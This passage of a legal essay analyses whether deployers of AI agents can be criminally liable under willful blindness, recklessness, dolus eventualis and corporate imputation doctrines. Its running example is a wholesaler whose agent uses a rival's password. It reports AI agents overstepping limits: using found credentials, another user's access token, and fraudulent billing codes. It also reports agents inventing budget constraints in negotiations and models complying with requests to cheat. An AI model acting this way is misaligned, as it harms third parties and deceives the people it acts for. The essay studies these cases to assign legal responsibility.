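Husak and Callender's main reason for leniency is that the typical willfully ignorant defendant is a "mule" who carries drugs for other people's profit. They could barely imagine how the organizers of a drug scheme could be willfully ignorant, and they thought that minor participants deserve less punishment than the people in charge. This reason does not extend to AI agents, because delegating to software allows an organizer to be ignorant. The wholesaler set the goal, chose the passwords and will profit from the prices, but it can still be ignorant of the break-in because the agent carries it out.

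Their definition also relies on a wish to escape blame, so it is open to Hellman's objection about the defense lawyer.

### Someone who would have stopped

Suppose two wholesalers, Reed and Marsh, run the same agent with the same passwords. Each thinks it is about 70% likely that the agent is entering a rival's portal without permission, and each has set the logs to delete themselves unread. If they had seen the login, Reed would have carried on, while Marsh would have shut the agent down and discarded the prices it had collected. She avoids the logs because she wants the prices and knows she couldn't bring herself to use them if she were sure the agent had lacked permission.

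One justification for the rule, which Simons put forward in earlier work, is that the willfully blind person would most likely have gone ahead even with knowledge. On this test, Reed is as blameworthy as someone who knew, but Marsh is not, since Reed would have acted the same way had he known.

Ordinary judgments of blame partly follow the same test. *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews experiments in which people read about a chief executive who launches a harmful product without knowing of the harm. Participants thought he was more likely to have launched it anyway if he had chosen not to find out. Whether he had chosen his ignorance mattered less to participants who were told what he would have done. People also blamed him less when the information was expensive to get. Overall, participants blamed the willfully ignorant more than the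 accidentally ignorant but less than those who knew, which counts against step 2 as a general rule. These ratings don't bind courts, but they matter in a debate that relies heavily on intuition.

The test has two weaknesses. It depends on what a person would have done, but criminal courts normally punish people for what they did. In one of Sarch's examples, a vandal would gladly have committed terrorism given the chance, but the law punishes him only for vandalism. The test is also more lenient toward the person whose ignorance did more damage. The break-ins would have continued even if Reed had read his logs, but they would have stopped if Marsh had read hers, so her decision not to look caused every later one. She is less callous than Reed, but a test that excuses her doesn't account for the harm that chosen ignorance can do.

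Experiments suggest that people like Marsh are common. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang let one participant decide how much money they and a stranger would receive. When participants could see both payoffs and chose between $5 each and $6 for themselves with $1 for the stranger, 14 of 19 (74%) chose the equal split. Another 32 participants saw only their own payoffs. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, the $6 option was better for both people. Participants could reveal the stranger's payoffs for free with one click, but 14 (44%) didn't. Of the 16 who faced the original payoffs, only 6 (38%) chose the equal split.

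Those groups are tiny, but a later meta-analysis, *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023), covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in similar experiments. When participants could choose whether to be informed, 40% avoided easily available information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone was informed. If the people who stayed ignorant account for the whole drop, about two in five of them would have been generous had they known. In that case, observers are often wrong to assume that people who won't look would have made the same choice anyway.

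These experiments don't measure legal blame. The participants kept a few dollars that they were allowed to keep, and they began with a 50% chance of doing harm, which many courts might not call a high probability. The experiments show that ignorance changes what people do, which supports having some rule against choosing it, but they don't establish whether Marsh deserves the same sentence as Reed.

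### Contrived ignorance and the duty to inquire

People who want deniability often get it by controlling a conversation. Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, describes criminal defense lawyers who rarely ask clients whether they did it. They ask what evidence the police might have, keep their questions narrow, and cut off a client who seems too eager to confess. He calls the strategy "Don't ask, don't tell". Simons describes an insider trading case in which a trader named Goffer told a recruit that he was "better off not knowing" where the tips came from. Another trader, Kimelman, joked that the source was a man fixing a pothole. The appeals court relied on that conversation when it decided that the jury could consider whether Kimelman had deliberately avoided the truth.

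Contriving one's ignorance can be blameless or criminal, so the contriving can't be what makes ignorance as bad as knowledge. Hellman argued that the lawyer's duty to the client can excuse contriving ignorance, but the trader had no such duty, and a deployer owes none to its agent.

Sarch tries to explain the difference with a duty to inquire. He argues in *Criminally Ignorant* that people are culpable to the extent that their actions show too little regard for legally protected interests. A person who realizes that a planned action may harm such interests has a duty to make reasonable inquiries first. Someone who deliberately doesn't inquire and then acts commits two wrongs, the reckless act and the breach of duty. Because both show disregard for the same interests, the law may consider them together, and the combination can be as bad as acting knowingly. This is most likely when checking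 would have been easy and the law recognizes no reason against it. Sarch therefore defends the claim that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge only for people whose breach of the duty was culpable enough. In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), he rejects the restricted versions of this claim that Husak, Luban and Hellman had proposed.

This account handles most of the wholesaler cases well. Reed and Marsh both suspected a particular intrusion and could have confirmed it in minutes, so both breached the duty badly. A wholesaler whose only worry was that the agent might send too many emails breached a duty to the people who would receive them. That breach can't add to the wholesaler's blame for a break-in, because it concerns different interests.

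Agule, in *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*, objects that adding wrongs together proves too much. Sarch reasons that the willfully ignorant person missed two chances to avoid the harm. But suppose Jewell had picked up the car in Ensenada, over 100 kilometers from the border, with the drugs hidden too well for him to find. Suppose he had thought several times on the way that the car probably contained contraband, and had kept driving. He would have missed many chances and might be more culpable than after a short drive, but convicting him of a knowledge crime for persistent recklessness seems wrong. The deployer of an agent that runs for months has even more such chances than Jewell would have had on that drive.

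Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, argues that lawyers and accountants have strong incentives to let themselves stay ignorant of clients' frauds, and that the present rule covers only conscious efforts to do so. He would also treat repeated, reckless failures to find out as knowledge if they are culpable enough. Under that proposal, a wholesaler that suspected its agent for months and never got around to checking might count as knowing. It would not under *Global-Tech*, because it took no deliberate step to avoid the truth.

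### Whether delegation weakens the thesis

Sarch compares the willfully ignorant defendant with a person who knows the fact that the defendant avoided. A wholesaler that suspects only that its agent will break some law should therefore be compared with someone who knows only that the agent will break some law. That person doesn't know of any break-in at the rival's portal, so even if the two were equally blameworthy, this would not help a prosecutor who has to prove knowledge of the break-in. Delegation weakens the thesis to this extent, because the deployer may have no particular wrong in mind. Jurors may be less careful about this than theorists, since Kirfel and colleagues report that people blame a willfully ignorant person who had only a rough idea of the possible wrongdoing.

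The opposing argument is that the deployer avoids responsibility by being vague. The best evidence is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 experiments in four studies. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report them. In the first study (597 participants), the researchers assigned people to report or delegate. In the second (801 participants), people could choose, and the figures for machines cover only the roughly half who delegated.

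| How the participant reported | Participants (study 1, study 2) | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personally | 152, 205 | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each roll, such as "if 2, report 6" | 142, 104 | About 75% |
| By picking example data to train the machine | 150, 103 | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153, 99 | About 15% |

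People cheated far more when they didn't have to state the lie explicitly. The researchers think a vague goal lets people profit from cheating while still seeing themselves as honest. The size of the effect depends partly on the scoring, because the dial had seven settings and only the accuracy end counted as honest, but the main results held when the team looked at the reported rolls instead.

These participants were not ignorant in the legal sense. A die-roll task allows only one kind of wrong, so anyone who turned the dial to "maximize profit" had a good idea of what the machine would do, but avoided saying it. The experiments therefore support the thesis most strongly for a deployer who has a particular wrong in mind and uses an open goal to avoid naming it, like the wholesaler who wants one rival's dealer prices by Friday. They provide much less evidence about a deployer who sends an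 agent to hundreds of sites with no idea where it might misbehave.

A third study is closer to how people use agents today, because its 390 participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language. Participants classified about 25% of their instructions as asking for some dishonesty, while outside raters put the share at 40%. The 25% figure is similar to that in the rule-writing condition and far below that in the dial condition. Participants did not ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of people. A deployer who types an instruction may therefore feel more responsible for it than one who turns a dial.

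The larger difference was in who obeyed. When 975 people received the same instructions, with a financial incentive to follow them, about half of those asked to cheat fully refused. The language models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) overwhelmingly complied. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rate may no longer hold. But a deployer who chose a machine because an employee would have refused has deliberately removed a safeguard, and that seems as culpable as deleting a log. The most effective remedy was a strongly worded ban on the specific misconduct, placed in the user's own instructions. It didn't usually eliminate cheating, but a wholesaler could easily add a sentence such as "do not log in to rivals' portals".

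Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation when people used artificial agents in a game where a group has to reach a shared target. It also cites earlier work in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. What people delegate and what they stand to gain seem to matter more than whether they use a machine.

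### From equal blame to equal punishment

Even if Reed is as bad as someone who knew, step 3 doesn't automatically follow. Husak and Callender compare him with a would-be assassin who misses. Many theorists think this assassin is as culpable as a successful one, since only luck separates them, but no court would convict him of murder, because murder requires a death. Husak and Callender conclude, as Kennedy did in his *Jewell* dissent, that the moral equivalent of knowledge is likewise not enough to convict when the law requires knowledge. Their conclusion rests on the principle of legality, which says that the state may punish only what the law already prohibits.

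Legislatures can answer this objection by changing the statute. Minnesota's environmental crimes law, for example, lets prosecutors prove knowledge with evidence that a person took "affirmative steps" to shield themselves from relevant information. Sarch also favors statutory reform where the courts' justifications fall short.

Agule doubts that such reform fully solves the problem, because courts would still be treating people as if they knew what they didn't. If reckless conduct is already a crime, a court could convict the person of that and raise the sentence for the chosen ignorance. If it isn't, treating ignorance as knowledge turns conduct that was not a crime into a serious one, and people may not expect that. The wholesaler's case falls mostly in the second category, since the federal intrusion statute punishes recklessness only as to damage. Husak and Callender are less worried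 about surprise, because people who avoid the truth to escape liability plainly know that the law exists. They seem right about Reed, who could hardly claim to be surprised.

Simons accepts the thesis in principle but would stop using the rule for now because, he argues in a 2021 review, nobody knows whether jurors can apply it accurately and consistently. The experiments he cites are discouraging. Francis Shen and colleagues (2011) found that ordinary people could reliably sort written scenarios into purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but could not reliably tell knowing from reckless conduct. People still had great difficulty with that distinction after Matthew Ginther and colleagues (2014) improved the legal definitions. In a further study (2018), participants ranked the mental states much as the Model Penal Code does, but tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment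 even where the law usually requires knowledge.

If jurors can't separate knowledge from recklessness, they will struggle with a rule that falls between the two, and may convict a merely reckless deployer of a knowing crime. But the participants judged short scenarios, without a trial or jury deliberation, and the studies concerned the Code's categories, not willful blindness instructions. The distinction may be real even if people apply it badly. Simons cites a 2017 brain-imaging study in which researchers detected a difference between people acting with knowledge and people acting recklessly.

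The same evidence counts against Simons's remedy. Jurors who confuse knowledge with recklessness will do so in ordinary knowledge cases too, and a pause in using the rule would not change those verdicts. Judges might also loosen the definition of knowledge to compensate, as Simons admits. He replies that allowing two routes to conviction almost certainly leads to more convictions than allowing one. He is also concerned about who is convicted, because supporters of the rule often have evasive executives in mind, but prosecutors frequently use it in drug cases, which fall disproportionately on Black and Latino defendants.

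If courts won't pause, Simons would have them require a motive of avoiding liability, or at least a highly culpable reason for not investigating. Either version would probably cover Reed, and Marsh's wish to go on using the prices might satisfy the broader one. Simons's other option is for legislatures to make recklessness enough for some crimes, with a lower sentence than for knowledge. Jurors in such a case would not have to decide whether a deployer who saw the danger and chose not to investigate was close enough to knowing.

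## Recklessness in deploying an agent

Simons suggests that legislatures punish recklessness in its own right, which the law already does for many offenses. In many states, recklessness is a sufficient mental state for manslaughter or endangerment. Under the Model Penal Code's definition, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant was aware of the risk, that the risk was substantial, that it was unjustified, and that disregarding it was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act.

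### Awareness

In American criminal law, people are generally reckless only about risks they actually saw. The U.S. Supreme Court discussed this most fully in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a transgender woman held in men's prisons, alleged that another inmate beat and raped her within two weeks after she joined the general population of an Indiana penitentiary. The trial judge ruled for the prison officials because she had never told them she was afraid. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the judge may have given her silence too much weight, but it rejected her argument that officials are liable for risks they should have noticed. To be liable, an official must know facts that point to a substantial risk of serious harm, "and he must also draw the inference".

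The wholesaler may have known that a rival's password was in the file and that agents tend to use whatever they find. If it never realized that the agent might therefore use the password, it was careless but not reckless.

Farmer had warned that officials could escape liability under such a test by claiming to have missed the obvious. The Court replied that jurors may infer awareness from how obvious a risk was, for example if others had documented it and the official had seen that information. The official may still show that the obvious escaped him, but he can't rely on having refused to verify what he strongly suspected. In the Court's example, an official knows that staff are using a single needle to give flu shots to prisoners, and won't listen to a subordinate who he strongly suspects will explain the danger. A deployer who keeps postponing the IT manager's meeting about passwords is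 in a similar position.

In 2024 the full Eleventh Circuit read *Farmer* to require that the defendant knew his own conduct created the risk. Under that reading, a deployer would have to know that launching the particular agent, with the powers it had, was dangerous, not just that agents can be dangerous.

The Supreme Court also chose a subjective test for threats in 2023. Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages that frightened her, and Colorado convicted him without proving what he understood about their effect. The Court required proof that he was at least aware that others could take the messages as threats. The Free Speech Center's *Counterman v. Colorado* quotes the Court's description of recklessness as "insufficient concern with risk rather than awareness of impending harm".

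Under an older, harsher English rule, a person who gave no thought to an obvious risk was reckless about it. According to E-Law Resources' *R v G & R*, the House of Lords overruled that rule and quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers under a bin behind a shop and left, assuming the fire would burn out. The fire caused over £1 million of damage. To be reckless in England, a defendant must now be aware of the risk, and taking it must be unreasonable in the circumstances he knows about. Unlike the Model Penal Code, this test doesn't require the risk to be substantial.

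Civil courts often use an objective test for recklessness. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an insurer that had used credit reports to price policies for new customers without telling them when a report counted against them. Federal law required a notice if a report led to an increased charge, and Safeco thought a first price could not be an increase. The Court held that a "willful" violation includes a reckless one, in which a company runs an unjustifiably high risk that it knows about or that is so obvious it should know. Safeco had misread the statute, but its reading was reasonable enough not to be reckless, whatever its managers believed.

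An objective test can therefore protect defendants as well as expose them to liability. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Court refused to extend that protection to companies accused of defrauding the government. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), the justices left open whether objective recklessness alone can support such a claim.

The two tests give different answers only for a deployer who missed an obvious risk. *Slade v. Board of School Directors* (2012), a Seventh Circuit case about a boy who drowned on a school outing, explains that criminal recklessness requires knowing of the danger, while in ordinary civil cases it is enough that the danger is obvious. If the wholesaler never imagined that software would try a stranger's password, a criminal jury should acquit it of recklessness, but a civil jury might still find it reckless.

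### Substantial, unjustifiable and grossly deviant

A risk can be substantial without being highly probable. Someone who points a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a friend and pulls the trigger has only a 17% chance of killing him, but that risk is plainly substantial. In *Punishment and Blame*, Simons gives the example of a cyclist who speeds along a path shared with pedestrians and is to blame even if he doesn't think a collision is highly probable. The seriousness of the harm matters too. A 5% chance that an agent will misread a price is trivial, but the same chance that it will delete a hospital's records is not.

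Whether a risk is justifiable depends on what the deployer gains by taking it and what it would cost to reduce it. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula for civil negligence in 1947. A precaution is worth taking if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Suppose the wholesaler thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent will use a rival's password, and that a break-in would cost the rival $20,000. Then P × L is $1,000. Deleting the password takes a minute, so leaving it in the file is unjustifiable. Taking away the browser would also remove the risk, but it would end the project, so the formula doesn't require it if the project is worth $5,000.

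Criminal juries don't do this arithmetic, and many jurors would object to weighing a rival's rights against the wholesaler's profits at all. But they should still consider the particular power that led to the harm, because evidence that agents are useful in general doesn't justify leaving that password in the file.

A company that weighs cost against safety will not necessarily be convicted, either. After a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives knew about the design flaw and left it unfixed to save money. The jury acquitted. Just Security cites the verdict as a sign of how high the bar is for convicting companies that make technology. Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict could reflect doubts about any of the four parts.

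To find a gross deviation, jurors need some idea of how careful deployers behave. The surveys of programmers suggest that skipping approval prompts or keeping no logs is too common to be a gross deviation by itself. Handing over sensitive data is different, since most of the practitioners in the Salerno survey would never do it. Common practice isn't conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless. Just Security expects the standard of reasonable precautions to rise as AI systems become more powerful and people understand their risks better.

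### Dolus eventualis

Courts in Germany, South Africa and many other countries recognize a state of mind between intending a harm and merely risking it, called *dolus eventualis*. The person foresees that the harm may happen and does not want it, but accepts it as a possible result of going ahead. The courts treat this as a form of intent. Someone who foresees the same harm but seriously trusts that it won't happen is guilty only of what German lawyers call conscious negligence.

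In the classic German case, from 1955, two men planned to rob an acquaintance. They considered choking him unconscious with a leather strap, decided against it because it might kill him, and hit him with a sandbag instead. The sandbag burst, so they used the strap, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice upheld their murder convictions because they had recognized the danger and gone ahead anyway, even though they would have preferred him to live.

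South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal applied a similar test to the athlete Oscar Pistorius in 2015. He had fired four shots through a locked toilet door and killed his girlfriend, Reeva Steenkamp, whom he said he had mistaken for an intruder. The court held that his mistake about who was behind the door did not matter, and convicted him of murder because he must have foreseen that the person there might die.

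In American law, recklessness covers both the deployer who accepts that an agent may break into a system and the one who trusts that it won't. Under dolus eventualis, only the first acts intentionally, so the second commits a different offense or none. German law punishes obtaining protected data without authorization only if the offender acts intentionally, but dolus eventualis counts as intent. A wholesaler who writes "I don't care how it gets the prices" could therefore have the required intent in Germany, provided that a court attributes the agent's login to the wholesaler. A wholesaler who writes "it would never do that", and has some reason to believe it, would lack that intent.

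The distinction is attractive for agents because it concerns the deployer's attitude to a harm that may never happen, but that attitude is hard to prove. German courts infer acceptance of the harm largely from how dangerous the act was and whether the defendant had any real basis for trusting that it would not happen. A sandbox or a successful trial run would therefore help the wholesaler as much in a German court as before an American jury.

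### Why recklessness fits a failure to restrain

Marjorie Knoller kept two huge dogs that she admitted she was not strong enough to control. She walked them unmuzzled through her apartment building, and they killed a neighbor in the hallway. As Just Security recounts, a jury convicted her of second-degree murder, among other offenses, and the California Supreme Court later held that this kind of murder requires awareness of "conduct that endangers the life of another". Knoller had failed to restrain the dogs, but she had not avoided any information about them, so nobody needed to argue that she was willfully blind.

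Recklessness doesn't require avoiding information, so a deployer who gives an agent all of a company's passwords can be reckless even if they read every log each evening.

Recklessness also avoids the dispute over practical certainty, because the Model Penal Code's test for recklessness is the same whether the agent's login counts as an existing fact or a result.

Recklessness is also easier to apply to many tasks at once. Prison officials who know that rape is common in their prison, the Court wrote in *Farmer*, can't escape liability because they "could not guess beforehand precisely who would attack whom". The Court cited the case of a Massachusetts nightclub owner whose patrons died in a fire, where courts upheld his manslaughter conviction although he did not know in advance who would light the match or who would die. A wholesaler that launches 5,000 price checks, expecting about five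 break-ins that a simple setting would prevent, may not know of any particular break-in, but it has consciously risked them all.

Recklessness is enough to convict a deployer only where the offense allows it, and the federal intrusion statute mostly doesn't. Willful blindness remains the better theory against a deployer who muted the alerts about one rival, because it can satisfy the knowledge requirement of a more serious charge.

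### Published evidence and plausible ignorance

Deployers will often say they had no idea an agent would behave as it did. *The Phantom Agent*, a May 2026 law article by Gervais and Nay, argues that this claim is getting harder to believe. It reports two of their own experiments.

In one experiment, an agent had to build a working server program with a login system while researchers sabotaged its environment. Required software was missing, files were locked, network ports were already in use, and settings became corrupted partway through. Across 50 trials, with the order and severity of these failures randomized, the agent never switched to a different goal. When a command failed, it almost always tried another approach instead of repeating the command, sometimes changing programming language. Trials with all four kinds of failure at once had the highest completion rate, apparently because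 small fixes could not work and the agent had to start over with a new design. In some trials counted as giving up, the agent had written complete code that could not run in the sabotaged environment.

In the other, two agents negotiated a software license, one for the buyer and one for the seller, in 100 sessions with varied starting conditions. They had broad goals, such as minimizing cost or maximizing revenue, but no templates or tactics. Every session ended in agreement, usually in under half the permitted rounds. The agents opened with extreme offers, made up budget ceilings and claimed cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

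Gervais and Nay conclude that a deployer who knows how such systems behave can't credibly call a harmful result a freak accident. As evidence accumulates, the "range of plausible ignorance" narrows. They expect courts to apply recklessness to deployments in high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare, and negligence to undocumented dangers. They add that because stress tests are practicable, failing to run them in high-risk settings may support an inference that the deployer was aware of the risk.

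The experiments support only part of this. The 50 trials produced no changes of goal, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that controlled tests don't represent all systems, and that the coding agent Claude Code designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human steering. More importantly, the obstacles were faults, such as missing software, rather than prohibitions. An agent that works around a fault breaks no rule, so the trials don't show whether it would also work around a refusal. The incident in which Claude Opus 4.6 used another user's access token bears more directly on that question. The negotiation results are more troubling, but human negotiators also bluff about their budgets, and this isn't always fraud.

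Publishing research about a danger does not make every deployer aware of it. Evidence in a law article shows what a well-informed deployer would have known, which is the test for negligence. For recklessness, *Farmer* requires some reason to think that the information reached this defendant. That is easy to show for an AI company, or for a bank whose risk committee reviewed the research, but much harder for a wholesaler of plumbing parts. Gervais and Nay accept that recklessness requires actual awareness, so their argument is best read as one about proof. The better known a danger becomes, the less a jury will believe a deployer who claims not to have thought of it.

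### "At worst" negligent?

Peterson and Nolette (2025), lawyers at the firm Wiley, are much more doubtful that prosecutors can hold deployers criminally liable. In the first example in their article, *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (scienter means a guilty state of mind), a struggling hospital tells an agent to prepare its bills to the government, maximize receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months the agent decides that the hospital needs more money to survive, and starts using false codes that inflate the payments. In the second, a small trading firm trains an agent to maximize returns within the securities laws, but the training material happens to include an outdated federal code. The agent concludes that spoofing, placing orders to move the market while intending to cancel them, is legal. Peterson and Nolette think the people involved were "at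 worst" negligent for not catching the errors, and that negligence isn't enough for these crimes.

The two articles disagree less than they seem to. Both of Peterson and Nolette's examples concern statutes that require knowing or willful conduct, so even a reckless deployer would escape liability unless willful blindness satisfied that requirement. Gervais and Nay write about offenses for which recklessness is enough. The articles do disagree about what deployers notice. Peterson and Nolette assume that nobody at the hospital or the firm suspected anything, and Gervais and Nay think that assumption is becoming unrealistic.

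On the facts given, Peterson and Nolette are right about the trading firm. It had told its agent to obey the law and didn't know about the outdated code. A general belief that agents are persistent would not have alerted it to that particular error.

The hospital is a harder case. Its managers put an agent in charge of the bills and told it to maximize receipts, which is close to the "maximize profit" setting that produced so much cheating in the die-roll experiments. They also told it not to break the law, which shows some care but could also show that they had thought about fraud. If the billing manager then noticed that receipts had jumped while the number of patients stayed the same, and left the agent running, "at worst negligent" would no longer be true. The phrase describes two examples in which nobody noticed anything, not deployers in general.

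Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes in the meantime. They also suggest that legislatures could lower the mental state required for some crimes to negligence, or remove the requirement.

### Drivers who relied on automation

Prosecutors have already charged people who trusted automated driving systems too much. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was there to take over if the system failed. Authorities said she was streaming a television show and looking down. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program and the show was playing on another phone.

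Prosecutors charged the backup driver of an autonomous Uber with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The Arizona Revised Statutes' *Endangerment; classification* (2023) defines that offense as "recklessly endangering another person". She therefore admitted recklessness, a worse state of mind than the negligence originally charged, in exchange for a less serious offense. Plea bargains often produce such results, so her plea is poor evidence of what a jury would have found.

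Uber's role is closer to a deployer's. It had deactivated the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on the human driver to intervene. Federal investigators mainly blamed Vasquez, but they also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and weak oversight of its drivers. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that investigators also faulted the system for not addressing "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Vasquez's lawyer told the judge that after Uber stopped putting a second employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time. Prosecutors had declined to charge the company, finding "no basis for criminal liability".

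The decision not to charge Uber is discouraging for anyone who hopes to convict deployers of recklessness. Uber had replaced a safeguard with a person whose attention was likely to drift. A company that turns off an agent's sandbox and has one employee approve prompts all day is doing something similar. But a decision not to charge isn't a ruling, and the danger of inattentive supervisors is better known now than it was in 2018.

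In the other case, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S was on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when it left a freeway near Los Angeles in December 2019, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) reports that he had faced more than seven years in prison but received probation, and that his was believed to be the first American felony case against a driver using partial automation. The court ordered him to pay restitution on the same day that Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars to fix the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention.

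In *Farmer* the Supreme Court called gross negligence a "nebulous" term that in practice usually means much the same as civil-law recklessness. California's test for it is objective, based on what a reasonable person in the driver's position would have realized, so the case against Riad does not show that he foresaw the crash. Still, the case shows that a driver who leaves the driving to software can be criminally responsible. The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) reports that experts saw the charges as a warning to others.

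Neither defendant is exactly like the wholesaler. Both were in the car with a clear duty to watch the road, and the danger was visible through the windshield. They resemble the employee who clicks "allow" more than the owner who chose the passwords. An owner can't be expected to watch every login in real time, so a prosecutor would have to rely on what the owner understood when setting up the agent.

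### A careful wholesaler and a careless one

Suppose that in both versions the agent enters the same rival's portal, and the wholesaler finds out when the rival complains.

The careful wholesaler gives the agent a browser, the company mailbox and passwords for its own supplier accounts. The wholesaler forbids the agent to log in to rivals' sites, runs a few trial tasks without trouble, and has an employee read a sample of the logs every week. But a forgotten email in the mailbox contains a rival's password, and the agent uses it. The wholesaler knew of some risk, or it would not have written the ban. It was not reckless, because the remaining risk looked small and it had taken sensible precautions. In *Farmer* the Court likewise said that officials who respond reasonably to a known risk are not liable even if the harm happens. At most, the wholesaler was negligent in not searching the mailbox.

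The careless wholesaler gives his agent the whole password file. His office manager points out that it contains a rival's password, which the agent might well use. He thinks there is about a one in three chance of that, but he needs the prices by Friday, so he launches the agent. He is far from practically certain that it will use the password, and he may have no reason to avoid the logs. But he saw a substantial risk that he could have removed by deleting one line, and he launched the agent anyway, which few careful people would have done.

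Changing one fact at a time shows how much each one matters.

| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Careless: nobody mentions the password, and the owner has forgotten it | Probably negligence only, though a civil court could find the risk obvious if the file was labeled "competitor logins" |
| Careless: the owner adds "don't break any laws" but leaves the password in | Probably still reckless, since the added words suggest that he saw the danger and they are a weak precaution |
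| Careless: the vendor has assured the owner that the agent can't log in to unapproved sites | Probably not reckless, unless he had reason to doubt the assurance |
| Careless: the owner keeps full logs and reads them daily | Still reckless at launch, and harder to excuse if he lets the agent continue after reading about a break-in |
| Careless: the owner deletes the rival's password but keeps no logs | Probably not reckless, because he has removed the risk he knew about |
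| Careful: in a trial task, the agent logs in to a rival's site despite the ban, and the wholesaler launches it unchanged | Probably reckless, because the wholesaler now knows that the ban doesn't work |

Approval prompts matter less than any of these. If the owner has no reason to worry about a particular password, he is doing what many ordinary users do when he turns the prompts off. Once the office manager has spoken to him, leaving them on would have given him another easy chance to stop the login, so his decision to turn them off becomes part of the case against him.

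## Whose knowledge counts: developer, deployer, user, company or agent

The careless wholesaler knew about the rival's password because his office manager told him. Suppose instead that the wholesaler is a company with forty employees, and the office manager notices the password but tells nobody. A court then has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. Lawyers call this imputation. Judges developed it for businesses staffed by people, and it is hard to apply when a fact appears only in software records.

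### Employees and senior managers

American federal courts generally treat a company as knowing whatever its employees, even junior ones, learn within the scope of their jobs, so the office manager's silence doesn't help the company.

The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) went further. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena, and a jury convicted it of 31 felonies.

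The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew on the job. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it for poor internal communications, which would be only negligence. The appeals court approved the instruction, because "Corporations compartmentalize knowledge" and should not escape liability when no single employee has all the relevant knowledge.

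At the wholesaler, a clerk may know that the file contains a rival's password, a salesman may know that the rival admits only approved dealers, and a technician may know that the agent tries any password it finds. None of them expects a break-in, but anyone who knew all three facts would. Under the collective-knowledge rule, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew a break-in was very probable. This argument is hard to reconcile with *Farmer*, under which an official is reckless only if he inferred the risk from the facts he knew.

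The rule also pools only employees' knowledge, not their intent. To find that the bank acted willfully, the jury had to find either that some employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The jurors could judge indifference from the bank's training, its checks on compliance and its response to new information. That standard is looser than the one in *Global-Tech*, where the Supreme Court held that deliberate indifference to a known risk was not willful blindness. A prosecutor who must prove that the wholesaler intended the access can't do so by combining what three employees each innocently knew.

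The First Circuit may not have needed the rule. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". But the jury acquitted McDonough and both head tellers and convicted only the bank, and nobody can tell whether it relied on that head teller's knowledge or on the pooled knowledge of several employees. Other judges have been more skeptical of the rule. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. set aside a civil fraud verdict against a government contractor because the trial judge had let the jury pool employees' knowledge.

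English law has traditionally been much narrower. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that English courts attribute to a company only the acts and mental states of the few senior people who represent its "controlling mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a supermarket manager was not senior enough. A 2023 statute widened the test for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes, making a company guilty if a senior manager commits the offense while acting within their authority. Senior managers are people who play a significant part in running a substantial part of the business. The government later proposed extending the rule to other crimes. But one senior manager must still have the guilty mind, and it can't be assembled from what a clerk, a salesman and a technician each know. Failure-to-prevent offenses don't require the company to know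 of the crime.

The English test gives directors a reason to stay uninformed. If staff read the agent's logs but don't tell senior managers about them, the company probably knows what the logs contain under American law but may not under English law. An English prosecutor would have to show that a senior person deliberately avoided finding out.

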